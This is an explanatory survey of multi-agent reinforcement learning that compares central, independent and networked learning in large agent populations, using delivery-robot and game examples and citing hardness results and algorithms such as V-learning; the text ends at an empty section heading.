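# Central, Independent and Networked Learning in Large Multi-Agent Populations: Speed, Welfare and Robustness

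## Three ways to organise learning in a population of agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in an environment they share. An agent is anything that chooses actions and can change how it chooses them, such as a robot, a trading program or the controller of a traffic light. The reward one agent receives depends on what the others do. The system's designer can have one central party learn for the whole population, have each agent learn alone, or have agents learn locally and exchange what they have learned with their neighbours. The choice affects how fast the population improves, how much reward it receives and what happens when part of it breaks down.

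Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford have made the fullest comparison of these arrangements in populations of hundreds of agents. Benjamin's doctoral thesis, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (2025), brings together much of this work.

### A single robot

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on the pavements of a town. The state of a single robot is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which here means its street corner, its battery charge and the parcels on board. Its actions are to drive one block in some direction, wait, or plug in at a charger. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number, such as +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every minute on the road. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each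 situation it can observe. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over the long run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Many methods work through a Q-function, an estimate of the long-run reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following a policy. The best known, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update that follows every step:

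Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for driving north from the station is 4, the reward for the drive is −1, and the best entry at the next corner is 8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the experience gives an estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. This is 2.2 higher than the old entry, so the robot raises the entry by a tenth of the difference, to 4.22. Over many trips the table converges on the right values, provided that the robot keeps trying every action, lowers α over time, and drives in a town that works the same way every day.

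### A fleet

A fleet of three hundred robots breaks the last of those conditions, because each robot is part of the town in which the others drive, and all of them are changing their behaviour at once. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines it as a number of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function for each agent. Unlike in the single-robot case, the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions at that step.

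Maisonhaute and colleagues note that N agents with ten actions each have 10^N joint actions. A Q-function over joint actions would need a thousand entries per state for three robots, and more entries per state than there are atoms in the observable universe for three hundred. The problem is even harder when each agent sees only part of the world. Amato explains that finding the best set of policies then takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, even if all agents share one reward. The same problem for one agent with a full view takes polynomial time.

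A fleet's performance can also be judged by its welfare, which is the average reward received across the population, or by its exploitability, which is how much an agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose robots can reach the far side of the river by a long road, which always takes 20 minutes, or by a narrow bridge, which takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of the fleet that uses it. If every robot takes the bridge, every trip lasts 20 minutes, and no robot can do better by switching to the road. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, so exploitability is zero. If each robot instead tosses a coin, half the fleet crosses the bridge in 10 minutes, the other half takes the road in 20, and the average falls to 15. Welfare is higher, but this is not an equilibrium, because a robot that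 always took the bridge would cut its expected trip from 15 minutes to 10. The coin-toss policy therefore has an exploitability of five minutes, even though it gives every robot a shorter expected trip than the equilibrium does.

### The mean field

Each robot in the bridge example needed to know only the share of robots on the bridge, not which ones were there. The mean field generalises this share to every state. It is the distribution of the population over states, and it replaces a list of every other agent's state. For a finite fleet, the entry for each state is the number of agents in that state divided by N. With a hundred street corners and three hundred robots, there are 100^300 ways to place the individual robots, while the mean field is a list of a hundred fractions.

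The simplification requires agents to be interchangeable, with the same rewards and the same transition rules, and the others may affect each agent only through how many of them are where. The theory describes an infinite population, so its solution only approximates that of a finite one, with an error that shrinks as N grows. According to Benjamin, solving directly for a million agents may be very difficult, but one can solve for the infinite population and give all million agents the resulting policy. If some of them leave, the policy still works, and if the population grows to ten million, the approximation improves. By contrast, multi-agent methods that track individuals have been hard to scale beyond the low tens of agents. The assumption of interchangeability fits less well when a fleet mixes pavement robots with vans, or when a task requires particular agents to find each other.

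The framework has two versions. In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own reward against the mean field, while in mean-field control, the population maximises its average reward. A solution to the game consists of a policy and a distribution such that the policy is the best reply to the distribution, and the distribution arises when everybody follows the policy. In the bridge example, the game's solution is the policy "always take the bridge" and a fleet entirely on the bridge, whereas the control solution is the coin toss.

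The similarly named mean-field reinforcement learning is a separate line of work. It averages the other agents' recent actions instead of counting how many agents are in each state. Benjamin treats it as a different field.

### Who updates, from what, and who talks to whom

The ways of organising learning differ in who computes the policy update, whose experience goes into it, what each agent observes when it acts, and what messages the parties exchange.

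If the company's server collects every robot's trips, improves one policy and sends it out overnight, the server is a central learner, a single party that computes updates for the whole population, whatever data it uses. In independent learning, each robot updates from its own trips, with no messages and no server. In networked learning, each robot also updates locally, but then exchanges policies, parameters or estimates with the robots it can reach. These links form a communication network, which may change as the robots move.

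| Architecture | Who computes the update | Whose experience it uses | What each agent observes when acting | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central learner with pooled data | One party, for everyone | All agents' | Its own situation, or everyone's if control is central too | Experience to the centre, policies or commands back |
| Central-agent learning (mean-field version) | One party, for everyone | One representative agent's | Its own state, sometimes also the mean field | Copies of the policy from the centre to all |
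| Independent learning | Each agent, for itself | Its own | Its own state, sometimes also the mean field | None |
| Networked learning | Each agent, followed by an exchange | Its own, plus whatever neighbours' messages carry | Its own state, sometimes also an estimate of the mean field | Policies, parameters or estimates between neighbours |

As the second row shows, the central learner in most mean-field algorithms learns from the samples of one representative agent and copies the resulting policy to all the others. Benjamin therefore prefers the term "central-agent learning". This often surprises newcomers, who expect a central learner to use data from every agent. Learning from one agent is convenient in theory because interchangeable agents can be represented by any one of them, but it leaves almost all of the population's data unused.

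What an agent observes is a separate choice from how it learns. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, analysed independent learners at four levels of observation: the global state, the agent's own state with the mean field, its own state with a compressed summary of the mean field, and its own state alone. For example, a robot that receives a city-wide congestion map but learns only from its own trips is still an independent learner.

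### Training and execution

The literature sorts methods into three groups, according to whether a central party takes part in both learning and acting, in learning only, or in neither. Under central training with central execution, information from all the agents is available both while they learn and while they act. In the simplest form, the server controls every robot as if the fleet were one large machine. Under central training with decentralised execution, a central party helps during learning, and each agent then acts on its own observations. The central party may provide a central critic, which is a value estimate trained on all agents' information and set aside after training. Amato describes this group as the most common of the three and the only one that requires a separate training phase. Under decentralised training with decentralised execution, agents have no central help at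 either stage, and each can run its own copy of any single-agent method.

Local execution can raise costs even when training is central. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on a maintenance problem small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan. Four components deteriorate, and one agent per component decides when to inspect and repair it. When the system needed all four components to work, the learned policies cost on average 0.3% more than the central plan. When one working component was enough, the gap averaged 10.3%, and it was 6.3% for the best algorithm. In the second system, the agents have to coordinate on which of them will pay for repairs. The averages pool algorithms with different kinds of training, so they measure the added cost of local control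 but not how much more it would cost if each agent also learned alone.

Networked learning fits none of the three groups neatly, because it has no central party, yet its agents learn from more than their own experience. This is one reason the word "decentralised" is ambiguous. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "fully decentralized" as a synonym for independent learning and rules out communication between agents. Benjamin uses the same word in the title of a thesis about agents that communicate constantly. Benjamin also points to mean-field papers that claim decentralisation because agents carry out their policies using local information, even though a central method derives those policies. Two "decentralised" results may therefore involve agents that don't communicate, agents that do,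 or copies of a single central policy. The terms "independent" and "networked" avoid this ambiguity.

### Tan's hunters

The question of what agents gain by sharing goes back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which compared several kinds of cooperation with a benchmark of independent agents. Hunters on a grid chased prey that moved at random. A hunter could move up, down, left or right, and it saw the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited visual field. It received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one. Each hunter used Q-learning, and Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture, both during training and after the policies had settled.

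In the first experiment, the hunters shared sensations. Each told its partner what it saw, so a hunter with no prey in view could head for the prey its partner had seen. This helped when the hunters could see far, but it slowed training with the shortest visual field, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

The second experiment bears more directly on the architectures, although Tan did not describe it in those terms. Two hunters, each able to catch prey alone, shared what they had learned in one of three ways. Some pairs used a single policy. According to a footnote, one agent kept the policy, and the other sent it sensations and rewards and received actions in return. This is central learning with central execution. Other pairs kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps, which is networked learning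 on a network of two agents. A third group shared whole episodes, so after one hunter caught prey, its partner could replay the chase and update its own policy from it.

All three methods learned faster than independent hunters early in training, by a statistically significant margin, but the independent hunters eventually learned equally good policies. This first small comparison did not establish a ranking among the three methods, and a central policy did about as well as an exchange of policies.

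The results were different when a capture required two hunters at once. Independent hunters that could not see their partner often chased different prey, and their performance never settled at a good level. Hunters that could see their partner learned more slowly at first, because the extra information gave them more states to explore, but they eventually did far better. They were also independent learners and exchanged no messages, so their gain came from observation and is little evidence about the effects of communication.

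Tan also calculated that a hunter exchanging policies sends at most (N − 1) × P × F bits of information per step, where N is the number of hunters, P the size of a policy in bits and F the frequency of exchange. This amount is modest for two hunters with a small table, but in a fleet of three hundred, each robot would send its policy to 299 others. A network that links each robot to four neighbours reduces that factor to four, but information then needs several communication rounds to cross the fleet. The maximum is the network diameter, the number of links on the shortest path between the two agents farthest apart.

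### The yardsticks

Tan measured learning speed in steps and communication in bits. Larger populations require more measures, and an architecture that does best on one may do worse on another.

Speed can be measured in at least three ways. Theorists usually count samples, and a method's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs to reach a given accuracy. An operator may care more about elapsed time. If three hundred robots each drive for 1,000 steps, the fleet generates 300,000 samples. A central learner with pooled data can use all of them, a central-agent learner uses the 1,000 from its representative, and each independent robot uses its own 1,000. The elapsed time is the same in every case. The third measure is computation. Three hundred robots that each update a policy do three hundred times as much computation as a single representative, although they do it in parallel on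 their own processors. When agents exchange messages, the number of bits sent and the time each communication round takes also matter.

The quality of what the agents learn needs separate measures. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and its average over the population is the usual measure of welfare. Exploitability measures how far the population is from a Nash equilibrium. On the bridge, the same policy scores well on one measure and badly on the other, so a paper that reports only one can make it look like a success or a failure. Benjamin tracks both in the mean-field games, and in the tabular experiments also tracks policy divergence, the summed distance between the agents' policies and a common reference policy.

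The last measure is performance after a fault. A central learner can be a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone stops the whole system from working or improving. Benjamin gives the example of a city whose autonomous vehicles all depend on one server, so the road network stops if the server crashes. This is true if the server also drives the vehicles. If it only trains the policy and each vehicle carries a copy, traffic keeps moving after a crash but learning stops, which may go unnoticed until the roads change.

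## Independent learning: each agent treats the others as part of its environment

A fleet of independent learners has no training server that could crash. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, list other advantages: total computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, no agent needs to know how many others there are, and designers can often reuse single-agent methods directly. But the other robots keep changing the environment in which each robot learns.

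### One update in a changing environment

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied the problem in its smallest form. Two agents choose actions at the same moment, both receive the same reward, and the game starts again. There are no states to move between, so the Q-learning update loses its look-ahead term:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

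Suppose two robots have to meet for a handover at either the north or the south corner. Each earns 10 if they choose the same corner and 0 if they don't. The first robot usually picks the corner with the higher entry in its table, but sometimes picks the other one to explore. It then moves its entry for the corner it picked a fraction α of the way towards the reward, without using its partner's choice in the calculation. With an entry of 5 and α = 0.1, a successful meeting raises the entry to 5.5 and a missed one lowers it to 4.5.

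While the partner picks each corner half of the time, both entries stay near 5. If the partner then learns to choose north 80% of the time, north becomes worth 8 to the first robot and south 2, although the town and the task have not changed. The first robot's older experience is now out of date. When the first robot responds by going north more often, it changes the correct values in the partner's table too. Claus and Boutilier describe this as learning in a nonstationary environment, where Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies.

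In a game with states, the other agents' learning also changes where an action leads. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, describe what one agent faces during a single episode t, in which all the others keep their policies fixed. It is an ordinary single-agent problem whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the others' actions b:

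r_t(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, b) ]  and  P_t(s′ | s, a) = E[ P(s′ | s, a, b) ]

The other agents update their policies before the next episode, so both averages change slightly, by an amount that depends on how far those policies have moved. Agents that learn slowly therefore give each other a steadier environment, and several algorithms are designed to use this.

Rewards also become harder to interpret. Martinez and colleagues point out that a poor return may come from the agent's own bad action, a teammate's incompatible choice or an opponent's effective reply, and the agent cannot tell which from the reward alone. To address this, they train predictive models in advance, using a simulator that restarts from the same moment once for each action the agent could have taken. Each agent then uses a frozen copy of the models while it learns alone. This raised scores on three small benchmark tasks,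 but it requires a simulator that can replay everyone's behaviour, which a robot learning alone on the street does not have.

### The climbing game

Independent learners can succeed even though their environment keeps changing. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials of a game with the same rewards as the handover. Their independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. The agents explored less over time, so each became more predictable to the other.

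The climbing game, from the same paper, is harder. Both players receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both players choose a. At the start, however, both explore more or less at random. Against a random partner, the row player averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c, so it learns to avoid a, the only action that could earn 11, and moves to c. The column player's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it also moves to c, and the pair arrive at (c, c), worth 5.

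From there the players can improve one at a time. While the column player plays c, the row player does better with b, which pays 6. The column player then does better by switching to b too, which pays 7. The improvements stop at (b, b), because a player who switches to a alone receives −30. If the column player mixes a and b, action a becomes the row player's best choice only when the column player picks a more than about 73% of the time, which a partner that explores only occasionally will never do. The pair has reached a Nash equilibrium worth 7, and they can get 11 only by switching simultaneously.

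Claus and Boutilier varied the size of the penalty in a related game. Players receive 10 at either of two good equilibria and 2 at a safe one, but they receive a penalty k if they aim for different good equilibria. Against a random partner, the safe action has the highest expected reward whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, the learners were almost certain to end at the safe equilibrium, and the chance of reaching a good one rose as k approached zero.

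Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe the partner's choice and keep an entry for every pair of actions. Across their experiments, these learners did not perform much differently from independent ones. A joint-action learner can record that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but when it chooses an action, it weights its entries by how often the partner has played each action. If the partner rarely plays a, then a still looks like a bad choice. Claus and Boutilier therefore proposed optimistic exploration, which gives extra weight to actions that could bring high rewards with the right partner. However, an optimistic agent may mistake a lucky reward for one that good coordination would bring.

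### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

An equilibrium of the climbing game is easy to find because both players want the same thing. When players' interests differ, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even in a game where two players each make a single decision. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest of them. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) says that because of this difficulty, researchers often turn to two weaker notions, correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium.

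Suppose the two robots at the handover have different preferences. Meeting at the north corner gives the first robot 2 and the second 1, meeting at the south corner gives them 1 and 2, and a missed meeting gives both 0. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky. If a public coin toss sends both robots to the same corner, each gets 1.5 on average. If the first robot ignores the coin and always goes north, it meets its partner half of the time and averages 1. Neither robot can gain by committing to a choice in advance, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each robot tossed a private coin instead, they would miss each other half of the time and average 0.75.

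A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint policies from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. It is approximate with error ε if no agent can gain more than ε. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because an agent must have no reason to deviate even after it sees its recommended action.

Independent learners can reach such an arrangement by keeping their regret low. An agent's regret after T episodes is how much more reward it would have collected by always using the best single policy in hindsight against what the others actually played. If a robot earned 600 over 100 days and could have earned 700 by always taking the bridge, its regret is at least 100, or 1 per day. Learning is "no-regret" if the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, which means that total regret is sublinear (it grows more slowly than T).

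If every agent's regret after T episodes is at most εT, then choosing one of those episodes at random and having all agents play the policies they used in it gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. An agent that switched to a fixed policy would gain on average at most its regret divided by T, which is at most ε. The agents can learn this way without access to each other's objectives, which *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) calls "uncoupled" learning.

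Fast no-regret algorithms for games with a single decision have existed for decades, and they work whatever the other players do. In principle, they also apply to Markov games if each complete policy is treated as one action. But a robot with four possible moves at each of a hundred corners has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60, which is far too many for this approach to be practical.

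### V-learning and the joint action set

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, found a way to reach coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games without such enormous tables. With 20 agents and 5 actions each, a Q-function over joint actions has 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, entries per state. A V-learning agent stores only the value of each state at each step of the episode, together with its own action probabilities there. After acting, it updates the value of the state s that it has just left:

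V(s) ← (1 − α_t) V(s) + α_t [ r + V(s′) + β_t ]

Here t counts the visits to s at this step of the episode, and β_t is a bonus that encourages exploration and shrinks with more visits. The learning rate is α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With H = 10, the first visit replaces the old value entirely, the tenth moves it 55% of the way toward the new estimate, and the hundredth moves it 10%.

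The agent then passes the result of its action to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which adjusts the agent's action probabilities in that state. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and receives only that action's reward. The adversarial kind performs almost as well as the best fixed action for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent designed to make it fail, so it still works when other agents' learning makes the rewards drift. Each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step.

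Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning finds an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about H^5 S A / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length, S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest individual action set. In the example with 20 agents, A is 5, whereas the best earlier bound for a central method included the number of joint actions, 9.5 × 10^13. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes about A times as many episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length takes 32 times as many.

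V-learning improves on central methods that model joint actions because it never builds the joint table. A server could get the same bound by running V-learning on behalf of every agent. The bound still grows with the number of states, S, because each agent observes the full state, and S can reach 100^300 if the state lists the position of every robot in the fleet. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to large state spaces by having each agent approximate its values with a function instead of a table. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how well those functions fit the game, and its fully decentralised version assumes that the agents share a source of randomness.

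### Why playing the result needs a shared seed

V-learning outputs a procedure for replaying the training history rather than one finished policy per agent. Suppose training lasted 10,000 episodes. The agents draw an episode number at random, say 8,000. In the first state, they draw one of the visits to that state before episode 8,000, with more weight on recent visits. If they draw the visit from episode 7,412, each agent acts with the probabilities it used then. At the next step, they draw from the visits to their current state before episode 7,412, and so on. Each agent must therefore store its policies from the entire training period.

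All agents have to draw the same random numbers. Otherwise one robot might act as it did in episode 7,412 while its partner acts as it did in episode 300, and the proof does not cover that combination. The agents learn independently, but before they use what they have learned, they must all receive the same random seed in one short broadcast.

A second limitation matters when the agents have different owners. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier decision to Bach or Stravinsky, in which the first player may take a certain reward of 1.25 and skip the meeting. Before the coin toss, joining looks better because its average reward is 1.5. But a player who already knows that the coin will pick its less preferred meeting expects only 1 and will stay away. An agent that can work out its whole policy from the seed is in the same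 position. V-learning's guarantee covers only agents that decide whether to follow the coin before they learn the outcome.

Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm for the stronger kind of equilibrium, in which agents see their entire recommended policy in advance and still follow it. The algorithm runs centrally, requires a full model of the game, and takes time S(AH/ε)^O(n) for n players. Because the exponent grows with n, the method suits only a handful of agents. A company that owns its whole fleet doesn't need the stronger guarantee, because it can program its robots to follow the recommended policy.

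### The hardness results

V-learning comes with no promise about how well the agents do while they are learning. Foster and colleagues asked whether any efficient algorithm could make that promise: if all agents adopt it and run it independently, will each of them have sublinear regret? In single-decision games the answer is yes. For Markov games, they proved that it is no in three settings:

- In two-player games where agents use policies that depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD is easy.
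- In three-player games, the same is true when policies may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, under a slightly stronger assumption about PPAD.
- If the game is unknown and has m players, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with m, with no assumption about PPAD.

The proofs rely on an agent's ability to infer its partner's policy from past actions. Suppose a partner picks one of 100 stored policies each morning. Over a long day, an agent that tracks the partner's actions can work out which policy it picked and tailor its replies. If even such an agent has nothing to gain, the partners must at some point be playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the game they face at that step. Foster and colleagues showed how to build any two-player, single-decision game into a longer Markov game in this way. A fast method for finding a short list of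 stored policies with low regret would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

The limits also apply to a central algorithm that controls every agent and, in the first two results, knows all the rules of the game. They arise because the answer must be a short list of joint policies in which the agents randomise separately. Independent learners produce such a list automatically because they have no common source of randomness. A central learner can avoid the limits by coordinating the agents' random choices, but if it produces the same kind of list, it has no advantage in the worst case.

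Other hardness results do depend on who controls the agents. Erez and colleagues cite a lower bound for an agent learning an unknown zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) against an opponent free to use any policies based only on the current state. Over T episodes of H steps each, the agent's regret can grow as fast as the smaller of T and √(2^H T). With 30 steps per episode, average regret may not begin to fall until after about a billion episodes. This limit does not apply to a central learner that controls both sides, since it faces no opponent. The limit is also why most positive results for independent learners assume that all agents run the same algorithm.

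### The 2026 algorithm

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) examines how much is possible when agents share nothing, not even a random seed. Each agent keeps action probabilities for every state and step, and gradually shifts them towards actions with better Q-values. The main innovation is a learning rate that varies by step. A change of policy early in an episode alters which states the agents reach later, so the algorithm learns slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. At step h, the learning rate is proportional to T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). For ten-step episodes (H = 10) and a million episodes of training (T = 1,000,000), the last step learns about 170,000 times as fast as the first.

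After T episodes, the agents' history of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). For H = 10 the exponent is −3/31, so halving the error takes 2^(31/3), or about 1,300, times as many episodes, compared with four times for V-learning. For H = 20 the factor is about 1.3 million. These figures ignore the constants, which are also large. One contains the square of the number of agents and the seventh power of H, and when H = 10 it is also raised to the power 31/3 in the formula for the required number of episodes.

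In the basic version, each agent receives its exact Q-values after every episode, which a robot in the field could not obtain. In a second version, each agent estimates its Q-values using only its own experience. All agents keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes and then update together, so they need a common timetable even though they send no messages. This version also requires the agents to reach every state reasonably often. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested both versions on four small games, including a congestion game and a three-player public-goods game. The error fell in all four, but they had chosen games in which every state occurs at least 5% of the time whatever the agents do.

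With a discount factor, distant rewards hardly matter, so the algorithm can cut the game off after a fixed number of steps. If γ = 0.9, the loss per step is at most 1 and the target error ε is 0.1, the cutoff is 51 steps. The number of episodes needed then grows roughly like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). This quasi-polynomial growth is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues believe theirs is the first algorithm with a sub-exponential guarantee for independent learners in general discounted games. The result is a theoretical advance, but with a 51-step cutoff the guarantee would still require far too many episodes to be practical.

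They also showed that a much better algorithm of this type is unlikely. If the standard hard problem in PPAD takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a short list of separately randomised policies that forms a sufficiently accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in every discounted game. This assumption is stronger than the one Foster and colleagues used for two players. This limit, too, holds for central algorithms.

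### How the positive and negative results fit together

V-learning runs in polynomial time. This is compatible with the lower bounds, which rule out polynomial-time algorithms for a similar task with a different output.

| Result | What the algorithm may use | What it has to produce | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | Own actions and rewards, the shared state, a common seed during play | A coarse correlated equilibrium that agents play by redrawing past policies together at every step | Polynomial |
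| Lower bounds of Foster and colleagues | Anything, including central control | A short list of separately randomised policies with low regret for every agent | No polynomial-time algorithm; exponential in the number of agents if the game is unknown |
| Algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues | Exact Q-values, or own experience if agents reach every state often enough; no common seed | A list of separately randomised policies, long enough to reach the target error | Exponential in the episode length; quasi-polynomial with a fixed discount factor |
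| Lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues | Anything, including central control | A short, accurate list of the same type for discounted games | No polynomial-time algorithm |

V-learning avoids the lower bounds because its agents draw again at every step. This produces so many possible combinations over an episode that an agent cannot work out from a few moves what its partners will do next. Foster and colleagues also conclude that V-learning agents must have high regret while they learn in some games, because the policies they use during training do form a list of the type the lower bounds cover. That regret may not matter to an operator who trains a fleet in a simulator, but it will matter to one whose robots learn while delivering real parcels.

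Another way around the lower bounds is to weaken the definition of regret. Erez and colleagues measured regret only against policies that depend on the current state, which excludes policies that remember a partner's earlier moves. In the 2022 version of their paper, they report sublinear regret for general Markov games under this definition. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 revision, say the sublinear guarantee holds only in games where agents affect each other's losses but not the transitions between states. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, but it would not cover robots that block each other's way.

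### Games with helpful structure

Independent learning has much better guarantees in some classes of game. Jin and colleagues proved that two V-learning agents in a zero-sum game reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in about H^5 S A / ε² episodes, and that each can play its resulting policy without a shared random seed. A variant of the algorithm replaces the long training history with one ordinary policy per agent. According to *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, the link between low regret and equilibrium in zero-sum games underlies work that led to breakthroughs in large games of hidden information, such as poker.

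Potential games are closer to the situation of a fleet. In these games, a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Every selfish improvement therefore raises the potential, so agents that improve one at a time cannot cycle. Games with a common reward are potential games, and so are simple congestion games like the choice between the bridge and the road. Wang and colleagues note that guarantees for independent learners in Markov potential games depend critically on this structure.

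Even there, the agents are only guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In the bridge game, every robot takes the bridge at equilibrium, although the coin toss would give shorter trips. The climbing game is also a potential game, and its learners settle on a payoff of 7 when they could have had 11.

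## Central learners: what shared information buys and what it costs

In the climbing game, a single learner that chooses both players' actions can try all nine combinations and keep the one with the highest payoff, 11. Three hundred robots have far too many combinations to try, so most central learners let each agent choose its own actions and give the centre a more limited role, which can remove much of the single learner's advantage.

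### What reaches the centre and what grows

A joint learner treats the whole team as one agent. It receives every agent's observations and rewards and chooses everyone's actions, so the agents need a link to the centre whenever they act. Its main drawback is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the maintenance problem of Bhustali and colleagues, four agents have three actions each, so the joint learner's neural network needs 3^4 = 81 outputs. With ten agents it would need 59,049.

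A central critic receives the same data during training but chooses no actions. It estimates how much reward the team will collect, and each agent uses the estimate to improve its own policy. In the maintenance problem, the critic takes 12 numbers as input, three for each component, and returns a single value. With 300 components, the input would be 900 numbers, which is still manageable. However, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues note in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that linear growth is the best case. A critic that has to represent combinations of what the agents see can grow exponentially.

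In central-agent learning, the representative agent's data and the policy stay the same size as the population grows, but the centre has to send out more copies of the policy. All the agents follow the same rule, so they behave differently only when their observations or random choices differ. The results for central-agent learning in large populations belong with the mean-field experiments. The comparisons in small teams mostly involve joint learners and central critics.

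### The policy gradient with each critic

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of its value (the critic). The policy of agent i has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and gives the probability π_i(a_i | h_i) of action a_i after the history h_i, which lists what the agent has observed and done so far. With a local critic, the agent changes its parameters in the direction

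E[ ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) · Q_i(h_i, a_i) ]

With a central critic, the direction is

E[ ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) · Q(h, a) ]

where h and a list the histories and actions of all the agents. In both formulas, the first factor is the change that would make the action more likely, and the Q-value determines how strongly to make it. The policy itself uses only the agent's own history in either case.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents who make breakfast without consulting each other. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks milk half of the time, a fully trained local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A central critic accounts for the partner's choice, so it values cereal at 3 when the partner picks milk and at 0 when the partner picks vodka. These values also average 1.5, so over many updates both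 critics push the agent towards cereal equally hard. But the central critic's values have a variance of 2.25, while the local critic's value stays the same.

The same relationship holds in longer tasks. A perfect local critic is the average of a perfect central critic over everything the other agents might have seen and done:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

From this, Lyu and colleagues proved that the two critics give the same expected gradient, and that a central critic gives the gradient at least as much variance as a local one does. The proofs assume that both critics have converged on the true values of the current policies, that histories have a fixed maximum length and a stable long-run distribution, and that the policies have the same form.

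The equal gradients explain why a central critic does not solve the climbing game. The critic quickly learns that (a, a) is worth 11, but the row player's update uses that value only when the column player also chose a. Against a random partner, the values for a therefore average −6.3, as they do for independent learners. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on (c, c), worth 5, while a joint learner always found (a, a). Unlike separate policies, a joint learner can make (a, a) more likely without also making (a, b) more likely.

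Real critics are never perfect, and a central critic is usually easier to train. If the partner in the breakfast game starts to pick milk 80% of the time, the right local value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and the local critic must relearn it. The central critic's values of 3 and 0 remain correct. In longer tasks the central critic's values also go out of date, because future rewards depend on policies that keep changing, but it still learns from less noisy examples. Designers must choose between a local critic, whose estimates tend to lag behind, and a central critic, which makes the policy updates noisier.

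### Benchmarks that hid the difference

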